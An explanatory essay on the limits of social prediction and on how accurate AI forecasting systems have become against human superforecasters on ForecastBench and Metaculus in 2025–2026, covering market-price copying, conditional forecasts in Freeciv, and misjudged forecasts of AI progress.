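Some outcomes vary even when the starting conditions are the same. *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market* (Salganik, Dodds and Watts, 2006) showed this with Music Lab, a website where 14,341 visitors could listen to 48 songs by unknown bands and download the ones they liked. Some visitors saw only the names of the bands and songs. The site randomly assigned the others to one of eight "worlds", where they also saw how often earlier visitors to that world had downloaded each song. The counts in every world started at zero.

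The visitors who saw no counts provided a measure of each song's appeal. Hits were bigger in the eight worlds than in that group, and which songs became hits varied from world to world. The best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but almost any other result was possible. Watts later gave the example of "Lockdown", by the band 52metro, which ranked 26th in appeal but came first in one world and 40th in another. The differences grew when the site listed the songs in order of popularity.

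The songs were the same in every world and the visitors were interchangeable, so no forecaster could have used facts about either to predict in which world "Lockdown" would become a hit. That depended on what the early visitors happened to download. *Leading the Herd Astray*, a later experiment with 12,207 people, showed visitors a reversed ranking, with the least popular songs at the top. For most songs the false popularity became real, as in Merton's example of a rumour that ruins a sound bank, though the best songs eventually recovered.

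Martin, Hofman and colleagues (2016), in *Exploring limits to prediction in complex social systems*, tried to predict how often Twitter users would share each of 852 million posts with links, using only information from before anyone had reacted. Their R² was 0.42 for all the posts and 0.48 for those with complete data. How often people had shared the same user's earlier posts predicted sharing almost as well as all the variables together. Information about the content alone gave an R² below 0.05.

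They then simulated posts spreading like an infection through a network of seven million users, repeating each case 1,000 times. A forecaster who knew the author and exactly how infectious the post was would reach an R² of 0.93 if all posts were equally infectious, but only 0.60 if infectiousness varied by 15%. The drop is probably because more infectious posts sometimes spread very widely, and how widely depends heavily on luck. A forecaster who had to estimate the infectiousness would do worse. The network was much simpler than Twitter, so 0.60 is only a rough guide, but it suggests that the real models had less room for improvement than their score of 0.48 implies.

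Forecasts improve once a post has begun to spread. *Can Cascades be Predicted?* (2014) reported strong results from predicting how much further a post would spread after it had reached a certain size. That helps an advertiser choose which existing posts to promote, but it doesn't help them decide what to write.

### From people to totals

Quetelet could forecast the number of forgers in France without knowing who they would be, because individual luck largely cancels out in a large group. Cantrell and colleagues found a small effect of this kind in scales that combined several survey answers, which had a median R² of 0.06, against 0.02 for other outcomes. Martin, Hofman and colleagues cite an earlier Twitter model that had an R² of 0.34 for single posts but 0.98 for averages.

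The cancelling works only if people's luck is separate. Suppose that everyone in the workforce has a chance p of being unemployed, and a forecaster knows p but nothing else about anyone. The typical error in her forecast of the unemployment rate is

√( p(1 − p) × [(1 − ρ)/N + ρ] )

Here N is the number of people and ρ is the correlation between any two people's outcomes, which is zero if the outcomes are independent. The table uses p = 5%.

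| Workforce | Typical error, separate luck | Typical error, correlation of 0.001 |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.69 points | 0.97 points |
| 100,000 | 0.07 points | 0.69 points |
| 100 million | 0.002 points | 0.69 points |

A correlation of 0.001 means a shared cause, such as a change in interest rates, accounts for a thousandth of the variation between people. A researcher predicting individual lives would hardly notice it. Yet it causes almost all the error in a forecast of the total for a large country, and adding more people does not reduce it. So poor predictions of individuals are weak evidence about whether anyone can forecast totals. Last month's unemployment rate is normally a very good forecast of this month's, though nobody can say who will lose a job. But the American rate rose from 3.5% to 14.8% between February and April 2020, when the pandemic hit everyone at once.

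Vote shares have the same problem. The 2026 Senate polls shared a lean towards the Republicans, and interviewing more people in each state would not have removed it.

Imitation makes people's outcomes depend on one another even without an outside shock. Suppose two equally good songs start with one download each, and each new listener picks one with a probability equal to its share of downloads so far. After a million downloads, the first song's share is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 100%. If the listeners had chosen independently, it would almost certainly be within 0.2 points of 50%. Voters copy one another much less, since most stay loyal to a party, so vote shares are easier to forecast than hit songs. Bank runs and uprisings are harder to forecast because people join them when others do.

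More records on more people can reduce errors in predicting individuals, up to the limit of how predictable they are. But to learn how shared shocks change a population total, a forecaster needs data on many shocks. Life2vec's training records cover millions of Danes, but only from 2008 to 2015, so they include only one global financial crisis.

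## How accurate are AI forecasters now?

An AI forecaster is a system built on a language model. Like a human superforecaster, it reads the news about a question, looks for similar past cases and gives a probability. Unlike life2vec, it does not need millions of records of one kind of event. Good human forecasters still beat these systems easily in the first half of 2025, but in 2026 the best systems roughly matched them in the two main live comparisons, the ForecastBench benchmark and the contests on the forecasting website Metaculus.

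### From question to probability

Metaculus runs dozens of simple forecasting programs, or bots, to compare the language models they use. Each bot searches the news and gives its model a summary along with the question. The model must write down how much time is left, what will happen if nothing changes, and one way each answer could come about. Metaculus also tells it that "the world changes slowly most of the time". The bot collects five such forecasts and submits a combination of them.

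More elaborate systems divide up the work. *AIA Forecaster* (Alur, Stadie and colleagues, 2025) describes one built at Bridgewater, an investment firm. The system starts several agents, which are copies of a language model that each choose what to search for next based on what they have read. If the question is whether a central bank will cut interest rates by March, one agent might read the bank's last statement, learn that the decision depends on an inflation figure due in February, and look for estimates of that figure. Another might count how often the bank has cut rates after similar statements.

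Single runs are unreliable because an agent can miss an important fact or start from the wrong base rate. Averaging many runs removes much of this error. When Alur and colleagues asked a language model to read all the forecasts and choose a final number, it did worse than the plain average because it gave too much weight to outliers. They got better results from a supervisor agent that finds where the other agents disagree and runs new searches to settle those points.

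The last step corrects the calibration. Alur and colleagues found that language models' forecasts tend to be too close to 50%, so an event with a true probability of 85% might get a forecast of 60%. They correct this with a slightly more general version of the formula that the Good Judgment Project used to push its volunteers' average forecast away from 50%.

Developers disagree about how many of these steps they need. Bastani, Kučinskas and Reynolds, in *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters*, asked two of the leading teams for their methods. The company Cassi breaks each question into sub-questions, filters search results for relevance and date, and combines several models. It skips calibration because it finds current models already broadly calibrated. xAI gave its model search tools and a way to run code, then averaged eight forecasts.

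Search matters most to accuracy. Without it, the Brier score of Bridgewater's system in a live test was 3.6 times as high (lower is better). The software around the model now matters more too. The best of Metaculus's simple bots came second out of 96 in spring 2025, but 18th out of 173 a year later, when other people's bots were making better use of their models.

These systems are also quick and cheap. In *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, describes asking one how likely it was that Americans would get half as many colds by 2040. It took five minutes and $8 of computing to produce an answer of 7%, with 212 sources. A rival system gave 8.8%, and a human superforecaster gave between 5 and 10%. These forecasts may all be wrong, and nobody can score them until 2040.

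### ForecastBench

The Forecasting Research Institute, whose president is Philip Tetlock, runs ForecastBench, which uses only questions about events that have not happened yet. Each round has 500 questions. Half are "dataset questions", which a program generates from regularly updated figures such as share prices, economic statistics and counts of conflict deaths. The other half are "market questions", which come from prediction markets and forecasting websites. A typical market question is whether Ukraine will hold a presidential election before a ceasefire.

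In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. Cassi's system was the most accurate of them. If it were exactly as accurate as the superforecasters, a gap as large as the observed one would arise by chance 41% of the time. The figure was about 15% for the systems from xAI and Google DeepMind, so they may well have been slightly worse than the superforecasters. On market questions alone, Cassi's system ranked above the superforecasters, which no AI system had done before. The institute considers market questions the better test of judgement, because a machine that can look up long series of figures has an obvious advantage on the other questions.

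ForecastBench turns Brier scores into an index on which higher is better:

index = 100 × (1 − √Brier score)

Harford's *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?* (2026) gives the scores for autumn 2026. The table adds the corresponding Brier score for each.

| Forecaster | Index | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Always says 50% | 50 | 0.25 |
| Ordinary people | 62.8 | 0.138 |
| Best specialised AI system | 68.8 | 0.097 |
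| Superforecasters | 68.9 | 0.097 |
| Always certain and always right | 100 | 0 |

Language models without special tuning scored just over 61. Harford notes that a forecaster could score 68.9 by giving a 68.9% chance to every event that happened and a 31.1% chance to every event that didn't, so superforecasters and the best AI forecasters are closer to guessing than to certainty.

AI forecasters caught up with human forecasters a little faster than expected. At the start of 2026, Bastani and colleagues estimated the gap at 0.017 Brier points, about a year's progress, and projected from the trend that it would close in November.

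### Professionals against bots

Metaculus compares a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten bots that did best on other questions. In spring 2026 both teams answered 99 questions, such as how many cars Tesla would deliver in the first quarter. The professionals had three days for each question and could discuss it with one another. The bots had an hour and a half and could not see the professionals' forecasts.

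For an event that happens, the bots' score is

100 × ln(bots' probability ÷ professionals' probability)

If the bots forecast 70%, the professionals forecast 60%, and the event happens, the bots get 100 × ln(70/60) = 15.4 points. If it does not happen, the formula uses the probabilities of that outcome, 30% and 40%, and the bots lose 28.8 points. If such events happen 70% of the time, the bots' forecast is exactly right, but they gain an average of 0.7 × 15.4 − 0.3 × 28.8 = 2.2 points per question. A 20-point gap is about nine times as large, roughly what a forecaster would lose by saying 62% instead of 90% for events that happen 90% of the time.

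| Season | Bots' average score against the professionals | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| Spring 2025 | −20.03 | −28.6 to −11.4 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.9 to 2.4 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | about −7 to 6 |

*Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone* (Wilson, 2026) covers the spring contest, and *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) covers the summer one. Neither 2026 gap is statistically significant, nor is the change between them. The range in the last row is estimated from Wilson's reported p-value of 0.935, and it is wide enough that either team could be several points better.

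The best individual forecasters are still mostly people. In spring, nine of the ten professionals beat every individual bot. In summer only four did, and professionals took six of the top ten places. Combining bots helps up to a point. The ten best bots together nearly matched the professionals in summer, while a team of all 274 bots scored −12.08, presumably because the weak ones made the combined forecasts less accurate.

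Anyone can enter the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal tournament with about fifty questions. In spring 2026, two people finished ahead of a bot from the company Preseen. De Neufville (2026) reports in *Tetlock Among the Machines* that on 20 August, with the summer Cup still running, bots held five of the top ten places, including first. De Neufville, a forecaster who works with Preseen, had written a year earlier that language models could not compete with the best people on social and political questions, but he has now changed his mind. He still compares Cup results to exhibition matches, and with so few questions, luck plays a large part in who comes first. The autumn Cup ends on 1 January 2027.

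### Are the human scores out of date?

Thirty-nine superforecasters answered ForecastBench's questions once, in July 2024. Every AI system since then has been compared with them but has answered different questions, so the institute that runs the benchmark has to adjust for difficulty. It acknowledges that this extrapolation becomes less reliable with time. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* adds that the superforecasters worked largely alone and hardly updated their forecasts, although discussion and updating are a large part of what makes them accurate. Good Judgment has a financial interest in the answer because it sells superforecasters' predictions, but the objection is sound.

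The adjustment also makes scores on the index change over time. On market questions, the superforecasters' score fell from 80.3 in April 2026 to 75.6 in August, though they made no new forecasts, because later questions were harder and the index rescales all scores to the current set. Only scores from the same date are comparable.

A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future* commented that comparing one language model with the median of a crowd of superforecasters is unfair to the model, since a crowd's median usually beats most of its members. This objection has less force now that the leading systems combine many forecasts of their own.

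The Metaculus contests avoid most of these problems, because both teams answer the same new questions and the professionals can talk to one another. Good Judgment cited them in July as evidence that people were still ahead "by a large margin". That was true of the results available then, but the 2026 contests do not support it. The institute announced a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026 but had not published results by the start of December.

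### Copying the market

For each market question, ForecastBench shows forecasters the market's price from ten days before the forecast is due. A price of 36 cents for a contract that pays a dollar if the event happens amounts to a forecast of 36%. A system can score well by repeating the market's price, and Good Judgment notes that one model's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it was given.

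Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, calculated the score a forecaster would get by submitting the price unchanged, and compared the benchmark's entries with that score.

| Market questions, August 2026 | Index |
|---|---|
| ForecastBench's own baseline models, without the price | 51.5 |
| The same models with the price | 68.1 |
| The price itself | 70.9 |
| Superforecasters | 75.6 |
| Cassi's system | 76.6 |

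Without the market price, the baseline models, which cannot search the news, were hardly better than a coin flip. When given the price, they adjusted it and made it less accurate. Of 527 entries, 442 were significantly less accurate than the price, and none was demonstrably more accurate after Dominus corrected for running 527 tests. The superforecasters and Cassi's system came closest.

This baseline affects how to interpret parity, because the superforecasters saw the prices too. One of them wrote that "the current market price of 36% is about right". On these questions, the best machine and the best people both started from a good market forecast and seem to have improved it by a similar, small amount. Cassi is designed to use the price. If its forecast differs a lot from the price, a language model reviews it, and this step lowered the Brier score by nearly 0.01. This is a sensible way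 to improve accuracy, like combining Google's flu estimates with the CDC's latest figures. But the result is little evidence of how the system would do on a question that nobody has bet on.

Bridgewater's results suggest that these systems' forecasts contain information that market prices lack. On 1,610 questions from busy prediction markets, the system was slightly less accurate than the price, but a blend of the two was more accurate than the price alone. A weaker forecaster can improve a blend when its largest errors are on different events. For example, if two events both happen, market prices of 90% and 50% have a Brier score of 0.130, and AI forecasts of 50% and 88% have a score of 0.132. Averaging them gives 70% and 69%, which scores better, at 0.093.

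### Leaks from the future

Some of the earliest claims that AI had matched superforecasters relied on backtests. As with the simulated polls, the language model may have learned the outcomes in training, and telling it to ignore what it knows does not work well. Search can also leak outcomes. A news article published before a vote may now have a sidebar with headlines from after it, and search engines often get page dates wrong.

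Alur and colleagues checked more carefully than most for search results that gave away the outcome. The program they built to find them flagged fewer than 2% of results. In a backtest on ForecastBench questions, their system's Brier score was 0.108, against 0.111 for the superforecasters. The system also did well in a live test on 64 market questions, but that is too few to distinguish its accuracy from the market's.

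Leaks cannot explain the 2026 results, because ForecastBench and Metaculus both collect forecasts before the events.

### Short, tidy questions

Forecasting contests need questions that can be settled soon and without argument. In Metaculus's spring contest, every question had an answer within about five months. ForecastBench asks only yes-or-no questions, and Good Judgment objects in *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* that most of its clients want a range of outcomes with reasons. Good Judgment also doubts that all of ForecastBench's market questions test judgement about unusual events, citing one on whether Messi would score more goals than Ronaldo at the World Cup.

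Many of the questions are also easy. In about half of ForecastBench's market questions, the price was already within five points of 0 or 100%. An excellent forecaster and a competent one will give nearly the same answers to such questions and get nearly the same scores, so including many of them makes the gap between any two forecasters look smaller than it would be on uncertain questions. This applies to the gap between AI and ordinary people too, so it doesn't favour either side, but a tie on the whole set is weak evidence of a tie on the uncertain questions.

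Nor do these contests test questions about the effects of a policy or about the 2040s.

### Interest rates, growth and profits

In July 2026 the Financial Times compared how well an AI system, the financial markets and superforecasters predicted the Federal Reserve's interest-rate decisions since November 2024. The AI was tested on past decisions, with controls to keep out later information. Harford and Good Judgment both report that it was as accurate as the market but no better. Good Judgment attributes this to the system's use of market data. For the April 2026 meeting, the system "relied heavily on market-based trackers", according to its own account of its reasoning.

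Good Judgment also says that superforecasters have consistently beaten the market on the Federal Reserve's interest rate decisions. Before the September 2025 meeting, they put the chance of a cut at 100%, while the market was in the low 90s and the AI was below 90% for a time. The Federal Reserve did cut. But for a single meeting, a forecast of 100% improves on one of 92% by only 0.006 in Brier score, and the Federal Reserve meets eight times a year, so the whole test covers about 14 decisions.

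Central banks have longer records with older kinds of machine learning. Since 2023 the Czech National Bank has had a random forest estimate the current quarter's growth on the same day and with the same data as its economists, who could also use all the bank's models and their own judgement. The economists' average error was 0.21 percentage points and the random forest's was 0.22, according to EconoTimes' *Czech central bank AI matches economists in GDP forecasts* (2026). Because the test is live, it is better evidence than most, but it covers only estimates of the current quarter and involves no language model.

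The evidence on language models comes mostly from forecasting contests. In Metaculus's spring contest, the bots beat the professionals by 3.5 points on numerical questions, many of them economic, and lost by 2.5 on yes-or-no questions. Preseen's bot also beat every human in a Metaculus finance tournament. Both results fit Astral Codex Ten's guess that bots are very slightly better than people in finance and very slightly worse at everything else, though the spring contest had few numerical questions. None of these contests tested forecasts a year or more ahead, the range at which economists missed nearly every recession.

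Companies also point to their trading profits. One founder told Alexander that his AI had turned $35 into $2 million in seven months on Kalshi, an American exchange where people bet on events. Another said his was beating the stock market by 25%. Alfred Cowles's work on forecasting services in the 1930s is a reason to ask how much of this is luck. In a fair game, the chance of turning $35 into $2 million is at most 35/2,000,000, or one in 57,000. If a million people tried, up to about 17 could succeed by chance, and we would hear from those 17. But Preseen, the company that made the Kalshi profits, has bots that have also done well in public contests with no money at stake, so skill is the more likely explanation.

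Profit measures something different from accuracy, though. An AI can check hundreds of small markets a week and bet wherever careless people have set a bad price. A superforecaster could do this too but doesn't have the time. When Alexander asked the founder whether he could multiply his money by the same amount again, the founder said no, because his system had already taken most of the easy money and similar systems were now competing for the rest.

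### Is there a human ceiling?

The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan predict that AI will not "meaningfully outperform trained humans" at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, particularly if the humans work in teams and have simple automated tools. In the passage that Astral Codex Ten quotes, they argue that this is because the irreducible error in such questions is high and good forecasters are already close to it. In chess, by contrast, human limitations left machines a lot of room to do better.

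The results of 2026 fit this prediction, but they also fit the opposite one, because a system that will surpass humans must first match them. In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, Alexander (2026) estimates that general-purpose models are about six months behind specialised systems, and he expects the general-purpose models to match top forecasters by the end of the year. He disagrees with Kapoor and Narayanan on most things but has found no decisive argument against them on this question. In July, he expected that it would be fairly clear who was right after one year and settled after two.

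Arithmetic shows that people have not quite reached the limit. If two forecasters give probabilities p and q, the Brier score of their average is

(average of their two Brier scores) − (p − q)²/4

When two equally accurate forecasters disagree, their average beats both of them, so neither can have been making the best possible use of the available information. The professionals and the bots are about equally accurate, and they do disagree, but the gain from averaging their forecasts may be small. If they typically differ by ten percentage points, averaging lowers the Brier score by 0.0025, which is little compared with a score of about 0.1. If they differ by twenty, it lowers the score by 0.01. Kapoor and Narayanan claim only that people are near the limit of forecasting accuracy, and a gain of 0.0025 would be consistent with that.

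The prediction would be less likely to be right if AI kept a clear lead over teams of professionals on new geopolitical questions that both answered at the same time. A large lead would show up within a season, but a small one would take much longer to detect because chance affects the scores so much. In spring 2026, with 99 questions, the uncertainty was 3.6 points either way. Two points is roughly the number a forecaster would lose by saying 60% when the true probability is 70%. Reducing the uncertainty to that level would take about 320 questions, and only some of Metaculus's questions are about geopolitics.

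De Neufville reports that top forecasters already use AI to find information and check their own analysis, which goes well beyond the simple tools Kapoor and Narayanan had in mind. A professional who can consult the best AI system need never do much worse than it does. That alone could make a contest between people and AI end in a tie every season, unless the organisers also include a team that works without language models.

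## Can AI forecast the effects of a decision, the distant future or a break in the trend?

AI forecasters have matched professionals on questions such as how many cars Tesla will deliver this quarter. But governments and companies often need answers to conditional, causal or long-range questions. A conditional question asks what will happen if something else happens first, such as what a city's crime rate will be next year if it cuts its police budget. A causal question asks how much the cut itself would change the crime rate. Forecasts on long-range questions, such as whether Americans will catch half as many colds by 2040, take years to score.

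### Why a correct conditional forecast can mislead

Alexander uses an election to illustrate the difference between conditional and causal questions. Voters often turn against the governing party when the economy is weak, and a weak economy often stays weak for a while. Suppose there is an even chance that the economy will be weak on election day, and that the opposition has a 75% chance of winning if the economy is weak and a 25% chance if it is strong.

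| Economy on election day | Opposition wins | Government wins |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | 37.5% | 12.5% |
| Strong | 12.5% | 37.5% |

Suppose also that, whoever wins, an economy that is weak on election day has an 80% chance of being weak a year later, and a strong one has a 20% chance. The economy is weak on election day in three out of four opposition victories, so the chance of a weak economy a year after an opposition victory is 0.75 × 80% + 0.25 × 20% = 65%. After a government victory it is 35%. Both forecasts are correct, but a voter who took the difference between them as the effect of the vote would think that electing the opposition nearly doubles the risk, when in this example the result has no effect on the economy.

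To answer the causal question, a forecaster compares the two election results while holding the state of the economy on election day fixed. Whoever wins, the risk is 80% if the economy was weak and 20% if it was strong. Researchers at the Forecasting Research Institute pointed out to Alexander that an AI could do this for many variables at once. Ten yes-or-no variables have 1,024 combinations, which would take a person far too long to work through but would only raise an AI's computing bill. At least one company does something similar, though there are no studies of how well it works.

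Keynes's objection to Tinbergen applies to this method, which needs a list of everything important that affects both the election and the economy. A forecaster can also hold too much fixed. If she holds fixed the tax rates that the new government will set, she removes part of the effect she wants to measure.

Sellers of AI forecasts now distinguish between forecasting what will follow an event and forecasting the effect of a customer's own decision. In *Forecast Conditional Scenarios*, FutureSearch tells customers to use a different function when the condition is something they control, such as how much to fund a project.

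### Testing the answers

A conditional forecast can be scored only if its condition comes true. Detecting a two-point gap between AI and professionals takes about 320 scored questions, so if one condition in ten comes true, organisers need to ask about 3,200. A causal forecast of an election's effect on the economy can never be scored, because nobody sees the economy that would have followed the other result.

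The best evidence so far that a language model can forecast the effects of a decision is GPT-4's success in predicting the results of randomised survey experiments. But those experiments measured how people answered a question after reading a short message, which is very different from measuring the effect of a tax reform.

About a year ago, the Forecasting Research Institute found that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. According to Alexander, the systems seemed not to have fully grasped the concept of a conditional question. The researchers expect gradual improvement and think that AI is still worse than top superforecasters at these questions. They are preparing a benchmark that should measure this better within months.

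For causal questions, the institute uses Freeciv, a strategy game in which computer-controlled civilizations found cities, research technologies and fight wars. In *ForecastBench-Sim*, Lee, Merrill and Karger (2026) stopped each game at turn 60, gave a language model a written report on it, and asked questions such as how many cities one civilization would have at turn 240. Then they let the game continue and scored the answers.

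Since Freeciv saves its games, the team could also copy a game, change one thing and play on from there. In one test they switched a civilization's government to a republic, and in another they added 500 gold to its treasury, more than any civilization held at turn 60 in their printed sample game. All nine models tested, which date from 2025, moved their forecasts on average towards what happened in the changed game, but the gains were small, between 0.013 and 0.062.

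A further check on one model, Claude Opus 4.5, showed that it did badly because the game had changed, not because the question contained an "if". Its Brier score stayed at about 0.17 when the "if" changed nothing, but rose to 0.36 with the switch to a republic, much worse than always answering 50%. This may be partly because the model didn't know Freeciv's rules well. Ten human volunteers who forecast unchanged games did no better than if they had spread their probabilities evenly.

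The models also did worse the further ahead they forecast. On yes-or-no questions, the average Brier score rose from 0.205 at 30 turns ahead to 0.264 at 210 turns, so the longest forecasts were again worse than always saying 50%. For each treasury, the models also gave a figure that they put only a 10% chance on the real amount falling below. By turns 240 to 270, the real amount fell below that figure about half the time. It is hard to tell from 60 turns of steady growth that a war will empty a treasury, and the models apparently gave such disasters far too little weight.

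Newer models may do better, and Lee and colleagues describe the tests with changed games as demonstrations. Freeciv is also easier than the real world in one respect. Its computer players follow fixed rules and, unlike Lucas's workers, don't learn to anticipate a new policy.

### Ten and twenty-five years ahead

No AI forecaster has existed long enough for anyone to score its ten-year forecasts. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026) reports that the longer-range questions on ForecastBench that need the most judgement had not yet come due.

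A few results exist for long-range forecasts by people. In 2023 Tetlock and colleagues published scores for forecasts that experts had made in 1988 and 1997, looking 5, 10 and 25 years ahead. Specialists beat generalists at predicting which countries would acquire nuclear weapons, but not at predicting which countries' borders would change. The study deliberately chose things that rarely change, to give forecasters a good chance. Its results suggest that expertise can remain useful for decades on some slow-moving subjects. Similarly, the Political Instability Task Force's model lost little accuracy when it was used to forecast four years ahead instead of two.

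Agreement among forecasters can't replace scoring their forecasts against what happens. The two AI systems and the superforecaster gave similar odds of halving colds by 2040, but they could read the same articles, so a mistake in those articles would affect all three.

### The 5% forecast

Progress in AI is a hard test for forecasters because the trend has been changing. In summer 2026, according to Alexander, the top human and AI forecasters put the chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem that year at 5%. The Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million for each of these seven problems, and mathematicians had solved only one. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) reports that on 8 September OpenAI announced a proof that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow can break down, settling one of the seven. About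 10,000 AI agents had worked on the problem for 88 hours, according to Daily Baltic's *AI helps tackle Millennium Prize problems, but prizes remain unclaimed* (2026). In November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, used the company's AI, Claude, to prove another of the seven, the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns the distribution of prime numbers.

Suppose that an observer was 80% sure that the forecasters were well calibrated, and thought that if they weren't, the true chance was 50%. A calibrated group would be this surprised 5% of the time. After the event, the observer's confidence in them should fall to

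(0.8 × 0.05) / (0.8 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.5) ≈ 29%

This would be a large change of mind after one miss. But the calculation is fair only if the observer chose the forecast before knowing the outcome. If a well-calibrated forecaster gives each of a hundred events a 5% chance, about five will happen, and critics will quote those five forecasts. Some experts told Alexander that nothing needs explaining, because good forecasters are sometimes surprised.

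The wording of a question can also determine whether a forecast counts as wrong. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, Dan Mayland explains why he gave only a 2% chance that AI would solve or substantially help to solve one of the Millennium Prize Problems by 2027. The Clay Mathematics Institute accepts a solution only after it has been published, at least two years have passed and mathematicians generally accept it, so a solution would have had to appear by the end of 2025. His 2% will probably earn an excellent score, although AI solved one of the problems in 2026. For 2030, when the waiting period mattered less, he said 40%, about twice the median of the Forecasting Research Institute's panel. Metaculus (2024) asked when an AI working independently would have such a proof published in a peer-reviewed journal.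 In June 2026, the median answer of its 17 forecasters was December 2035.

Part of the surprise came from work that outsiders couldn't see. According to Willison (2026), in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, OpenAI used an unreleased model and began its effort on 1 September, after hearing rumours that others had solved two of the problems. Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster, a professor at New York University, had made a breakthrough on 15 August. A forecaster relying on published information in June had no access to any of this. The one public hint came in early 2025, when Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, said his company might be a year and a half from solving one of the problems. Mayland called this the biggest influence on his forecast, though he had to judge whether it was hype.

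### Is the error systematic?

Whole sets of forecasts are better evidence than one miss of whether forecasters underestimate AI in general. Epoch AI, a research organisation, helped to score a survey of 421 people's forecasts of AI progress during 2025. Todd (2026) reviewed his own and other people's forecasts over 18 months in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. In the table, annualised revenue means a year's income at the current rate.

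| Who forecast | What they forecast | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 421 survey respondents | Score on FrontierMath, a hard mathematics test, by the end of 2025 | 40% | 40.7% |
| Same | Score on a programming test by the end of 2025 | 88% | 80.9% |
| Same | Score on a hacking test by the end of 2025 | 62% | 82% |
| Same | Annualised revenue of three AI companies at the end of 2025 | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
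| Todd | FrontierMath score by the end of 2026 | 32% | 94% by September |
| Superforecasters | Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic at the end of 2026 | $90 billion | $100 billion by July |
| Over 1,000 AI researchers | Year when AI solves a problem like a Millennium one | 2054 | 2026 |

The survey's respondents forecast test scores well, but most of them had come through an AI newsletter and social media, and half expected machines to outdo people at every task by 2030. In Todd's review, superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress most. Leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic, and what they promised within six months typically took six to 18 months. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* cites an earlier study in which experts' and superforecasters' predictions were also too low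 on three older tests.

Some of the people whose forecasts were too low already knew they tended to guess low. In January, Cotra's median forecast was that by the end of the year AI would be able to complete, with a 50% success rate, software tasks that take a skilled person 24 hours (Cotra 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*). By early March the best estimate was already about 12 hours, up from five, although the plausible range was about 5 to 66 hours.

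Some forecasts of AI progress have been too high. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, checked their own scenario of very rapid progress and found that the measurable parts were moving at about 65% of the predicted speed, an estimate they later raised to 75%. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared forecasts of the length of task that AI can handle with data on real work inside OpenAI and Google. Extrapolations from test results were 33 times too high for OpenAI and 41 times too high for Google. Todd adds that most forecasters were right to expect little effect on GDP and employment by now. Forecasters have most clearly underestimated AI on test scores, mathematics and revenue, so raising every forecast about AI by the same amount would be a mistake.

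Many of the misses also share one cause, so they amount to fewer independent errors than their number suggests. Progress sped up in 2024, and in early 2025 nobody knew whether the faster pace would last. Todd's forecasts were often halfway between the old trend and the new one. If the errors in ten forecasts have a pairwise correlation of 0.5, the ten provide about as much information as 10/(1 + 9 × 0.5), or 1.8, independent forecasts.

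Repeated revisions in the same direction are a better sign of a real bias. Calibrated forecasters can't know in advance which way they will revise, because they would already have changed their forecasts. Within nine months, experts and superforecasters raised their estimates of AI's eventual importance, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). One such rise is weak evidence, but together with the earlier underestimates it resembles economists' slowness to cut their forecasts before recessions. The usual advice to start from the base rate may contribute to such underestimates. For example, people had solved one Millennium problem in 25 years, or 4% a year, but that rate doesn't account for AI mathematicians.

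Warren Hatch of Good Judgment has argued that machines are "backward looking by definition" when data are sparse and conditions are changing. Human forecasters were just as backward looking about AI progress.

### When many people use the same forecasts

A forecast that few people see hardly affects the outcome it predicts. If millions consult the same few AI systems, forecasts that change their own outcomes could become common. *Performative Prediction* (2020), by Juan Perdomo and colleagues, studies this problem in models whose predictions change the data used to train them next. Perdomo and colleagues call a model stable if it is still the best one for the data that appear after people have reacted to it.

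The pollster whose published figure wins the candidate extra votes shows how training can reach such a point. If she publishes each result as her next forecast, she soon settles at 53.3%, the one forecast that comes true. Her forecasts settle because raising the forecast by one percentage point raises the result by much less than one. If it raised the result by more than one, each correction would make the next error larger. Perdomo and colleagues proved more generally that retraining settles down if people's reactions are weak enough.

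Alexander asked two AI forecasters for a long-range forecast about a cause he supported, a treaty between the United States and China to slow down AI, with cryptographic checks on data centres. According to Astral Codex Ten, they put the chance of the treaty being signed at 1% and 2.2%. He kept supporting the idea because he thought AI forecasters were probably bad at questions so unlike the ones used to test them. If donors had believed the forecasts and stopped funding the cause, the treaty would have become less likely, which would have made the forecasts seem more accurate.

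Shared errors are another danger. Alexander hopes that hundreds of AI agents will one day bet on every question and drive the error down to the theoretical minimum. Averaging their forecasts does that only when their errors are independent. If five banks each have a 10% chance of missing a coming crisis, all five miss it once in 100,000 times when their errors are independent, but once in ten when they all rely on the same model. Using different brands of model gives only partial protection. Elliot Kim and colleagues found in 2025 that, on one widely used set of questions, when two language models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan showed in 2021 that a group can make worse decisions overall when all its members adopt one algorithm, even if that algorithm is more accurate than any member's own judgement.

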